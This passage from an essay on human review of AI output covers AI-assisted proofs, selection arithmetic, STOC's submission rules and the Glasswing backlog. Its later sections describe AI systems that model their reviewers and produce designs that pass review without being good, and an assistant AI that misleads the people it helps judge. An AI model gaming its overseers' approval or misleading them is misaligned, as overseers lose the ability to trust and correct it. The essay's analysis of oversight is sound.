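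Alpöge worked on his proof with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started Claude on an easier version of the problem, then directed it towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. So even though the main question was already famous, an expert had to choose some of the smaller questions along the way.

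People can also find new questions by studying an answer. Alice's machine would prevent this because nobody would see its proofs. In October, AI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts managed to understand the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

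The proof of the full hypothesis is much harder to follow. Alpöge's attempt to write it out ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians do want to understand the argument. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

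### Choosing among the answers

Another response to Bob is to let the system pick its own problems and have people choose the best results. If the system produces 10,000 designs, choosing one supplies at most about 13.3 of the bits in Shah's argument (log₂ 10,000).

Selection is a slow way to supply bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of designs people must judge. The council of the town with 30 streets could supply 30 bits by deciding street by street. To supply them by choosing among finished plans, it would have to look at about a billion plans, which at an hour each would take more than 500,000 working years of 2,000 hours. When people can say what they want beforehand, doing so takes far less time.

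Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 designs are useful, and reviewers pass 90% of the useful ones and only 1% of the useless ones:

*useful designs kept = 0.9 × 10 = 9*

*useless designs kept = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100*

These reviewers are right about 99% of the time, yet only about one in twelve of the designs they keep is useful. If each design takes an hour to read, one person would need 10,000 hours, or five working years, to read them all.

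The table compares some ways to reduce the work or the mistakes. It assumes that a three-minute skim passes 95% of useful designs and 10% of useless ones, and that mistakes at different stages are independent.

| Method | Hours of reading | Useful designs kept | Useless designs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every design for an hour | 10,000 | 9 | 100 |
| Do the same, then have a second person read those that pass | About 10,100 | 8 | 1 |
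| Skim every design, then read those that pass for an hour | About 1,500 | 9 | 10 |
| Read a random tenth of the designs | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Run an automatic test that removes 99% of useless designs, then read the rest | 110 | 9 | 1 |

A second reading adds only about 1% to the work and removes nearly all the useless designs. Skimming first saves most of the reading time. Reading a random sample can show whether a batch is mostly rubbish, but it is a poor way to find the rare useful designs because the sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of them.

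The automatic test saves the most time by far, reducing five years of reading to less than three weeks. It is a specification, so somebody has to write down what makes most useless designs useless. That can take a lot of work, and the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. But even a test that took 1,000 hours to write would save more than four of the five years, and people could reuse it on the next batch.

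The assumption that readers make mistakes independently matters because a second reading adds nothing if both readers misjudge a design for the same reason.

### Reviewers in 2026

Reviewers of real work are already short of time. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules in place, the public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers. If only one member of the programme committee read each paper, each of the 99 members would still have about 17 to read.

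The committee's explanation sounds a lot like Bob's worry. AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone would study it. So the new rules limit each author to five papers, and the STOC call for papers requires every listed author to be human. Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

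This is a form of staged review. Watching every video would take about 700 hours, or seven for each committee member, and reviewers needn't watch them all. The talk is a proxy for the authors' understanding, which is sensible to test at a conference where people go to learn from one another. But it would be a poor filter for a human-blind system, because an important theorem would fail until someone understood it well enough to give the talk. As the Riemann hypothesis shows, that can take much longer than checking the proof.

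Software flaws might seem easier to judge, because a flaw either lets an attacker in or doesn't. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models so they can find and fix such flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the results as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
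|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Of these, reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The last row makes the project look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, and that the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Repairing a flaw also takes work beyond judging that it is real.

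Anthropic's own reviews are a better measure of people's capacity to judge. In Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company says that in six months it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". At that pace, reviewing the rest of the 37,966 would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new. They are finding new ones quickly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the total rose by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. (VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.)

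Maintainers can now sign up to receive reports directly from the models, without Anthropic's human review, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*. This hands the judging to the people who know the software best, as Plato and Aristotle might have recommended, but they have no more time than Anthropic's reviewers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, judged six to be minor, and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

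KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. It checks every flaw and includes evidence that maintainers can follow, and it says maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. That is a much better rate, but checking each flaw takes time, which limits how many KIberblick can report.

### When approval is better evidence

There is still a good reason to consider leaving the judging to people. Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that people's approval is better evidence of quality when nobody built the system to win that approval.

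The engineers who test their AI's transit designs in a sandbox want a good network, but they can observe only whether a design looks good to them. If the system models people, it may produce designs that suit the engineers' judgment instead of the city's needs, and the engineers have no separate measure that would reveal the difference. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to students who prepare for a test by practising on past tests instead of learning the material. Their scores increasingly measure how good they are at passing tests rather than how well they know the material.

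The engineers need what Kumar and Garrabrant call an *independent audit*. They describe the problem in terms of mutual information, which here measures how much a system's outputs tell you about people's judgments. It is higher when the system models people. Some of this shared information is harmless. If a system designs good networks and people can recognise good networks, its designs will tell you something about their verdicts. The audit becomes weaker when designs and verdicts are related in other ways, for example because the system has learned that engineers trust a tidy map.

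The reviewers and their 10,000 designs help to show how much this matters. By the rules of probability:

*odds that an approved design is useful = odds that any design is useful × (chance of approving a useful design / chance of approving a useless one)*

For the original system, this gives 10/9,990 × 0.9/0.01, or about 9 useful designs for every 100 useless ones. Suppose another system models the reviewers, so its useless designs have a 10% chance of passing instead of 1%. If it also produces 10 useful designs in 10,000, the reviewers will keep 9 useful and 999 useless designs.

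But a system that knows what people want would probably also produce more useful designs. If it produced 100 useful designs, the reviewers would keep 90 of them along with 990 useless ones, and an approved design would be about as likely to be useful as before. So approval is better evidence of usefulness for a human-blind system only if knowing about people would have helped the system make designs look good more than it helped make them good. That seems likely for a bridge, because an inspector's habits have little to do with how much load the steel can bear, but much less likely for a difficult letter to a cousin.

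Counting useless designs may also understate the danger. A design that passes by luck is usually just bad, but one that a system has tailored to what reviewers miss could hide something much worse.

One critic agreed that losing independent audits would increase the risk from AI, but thought this mattered far less than building a system with the right aims. The critic also thought a system would need at least some information about people for the audit to be reasonable. This second point has some force, because reviewers can't judge a design unless it is presented in a form they can follow.

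Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models doesn't completely solve the problem. If engineers reject a flawed design, they will probably change the system and try again until a design passes. This process favours designs whose flaws they don't notice, even though the system knows nothing about the engineers. Suppose every new version has a serious flaw, and the engineers have a 1% chance of missing it each time. After 69 versions, they are slightly more likely than not to have approved a flawed design. The 100 useless designs in the earlier example passed in much the same way.

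Still, Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people. Engineers who rebuilt their system three times a year would need 23 years to build 69 versions, while a program could check millions of designs against a model of the engineers' approval before showing them one. Engineers could also protect the audit by holding back some reviewers and test cities until they had chosen a final version.

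### A second AI to help with the judging

One compromise is to keep the designing system human-blind and build a separate AI that models people and helps them judge. In an online discussion about human review of AI, one commenter argued that a committee is a physical system, so an AI good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's decisions. If that worked, nobody would need to spend five years reading designs.

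How much the assistant helps depends largely on which decision it predicts. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people want on reflection from what they approve of with limited time and information. An assistant that perfectly predicted the hour-long reviews would pass the same 100 useless designs as the reviewers. It would help more if it predicted what they would think after studying a design for a month, but people might first have to do many month-long reviews to train it.

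AI systems can also disagree with people about what matters. KIberblick mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of software flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a similar weakness. They found serious faults but buried them among minor ones. STOC allows its reviewers to use language models, but only "to support, not replace, their judgment".

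The compromise also gives up some of the independence that made human-blind systems attractive. An assistant with a good model of people could mislead them about the designs it recommended, so they would have to trust the assistant instead of the designer. The designing system still couldn't adapt its designs to the reviewers, but this advantage shrinks as the assistant does more of the choosing. If the assistant scores a million designs and shows people only the best, it applies about 20 bits of selection, and the winner may be the design that benefits most from the assistant's mistakes. If engineers also trained the designing system on those scores, it could learn what people approve of and stop being human-blind.

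An assistant that only pointed out possible faults would leave people's judgment more independent. For example, if it reported that the last bus left a hospital before the evening shift ended, people could check the timetable and decide for themselves how much that mattered.

People could also check the assistant by reviewing some of its decisions. The designs it keeps are easy to check: if it keeps 100 of the 10,000, people can read them all in 100 hours. Finding useful designs it has rejected is much harder. Suppose it rejects five of the ten useful designs. Those five are among 9,900 rejected ones, and reviewers who spent 300 hours reading a random sample of these would have only about a one in seven chance of finding any of the five.
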